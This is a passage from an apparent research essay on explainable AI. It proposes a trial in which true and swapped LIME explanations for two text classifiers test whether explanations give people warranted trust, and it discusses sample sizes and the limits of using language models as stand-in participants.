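To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare true explanations with false ones that look just as good. Existing attempts come close. Kaur and colleagues' scrambled charts had the normal format but put odd features at the top, so people could have become suspicious without knowing anything about the model. A 2026 study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, shuffled the explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians, and experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be plausible. That tests whether clinicians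 notice implausible explanations, but false explanations that sound right are more dangerous.

The two religion classifiers could be used to avoid this problem. Researchers could choose posts that both classifiers label the same way, run LIME on each classifier, and delete words to confirm that the charts are right. One group of participants would see each classifier with its own charts. A second group of the same size would see the charts swapped, so that the classifier that relies on headers appeared to use sensible words. Every chart would then appear equally often as a true explanation and as a false one. A third group would see only the classifiers' answers and confidence.

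Participants would then judge new web pages with advice from one of the classifiers. If the charts guide people, those with true charts should catch more of the bad classifier's mistakes than the third group, and those with swapped charts should catch fewer. If charts merely make any model more convincing, both groups should follow wrong advice more often than the third group does.

People shown swapped charts couldn't tell that they had been swapped, so this would test trust in the classifier, not in the explanation. To test trust in the explanation, researchers could let some participants delete words from the posts and rerun the classifier. If these participants stopped believing the false charts but still believed the true ones, their trust in the explanations would depend on whether they were true, as warranted trust should.

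The trial would need many human participants, preferably ones who do the job in question. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could not distinguish an improvement of 2.3 points from none. A similar trial would need about 2,100 for a gain of that size to fall just outside the margin of error. Language models would be cheaper than human participants, and some researchers now use them to test whether explanations make a model predictable. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations, so their success would not show that the explanations had helped.
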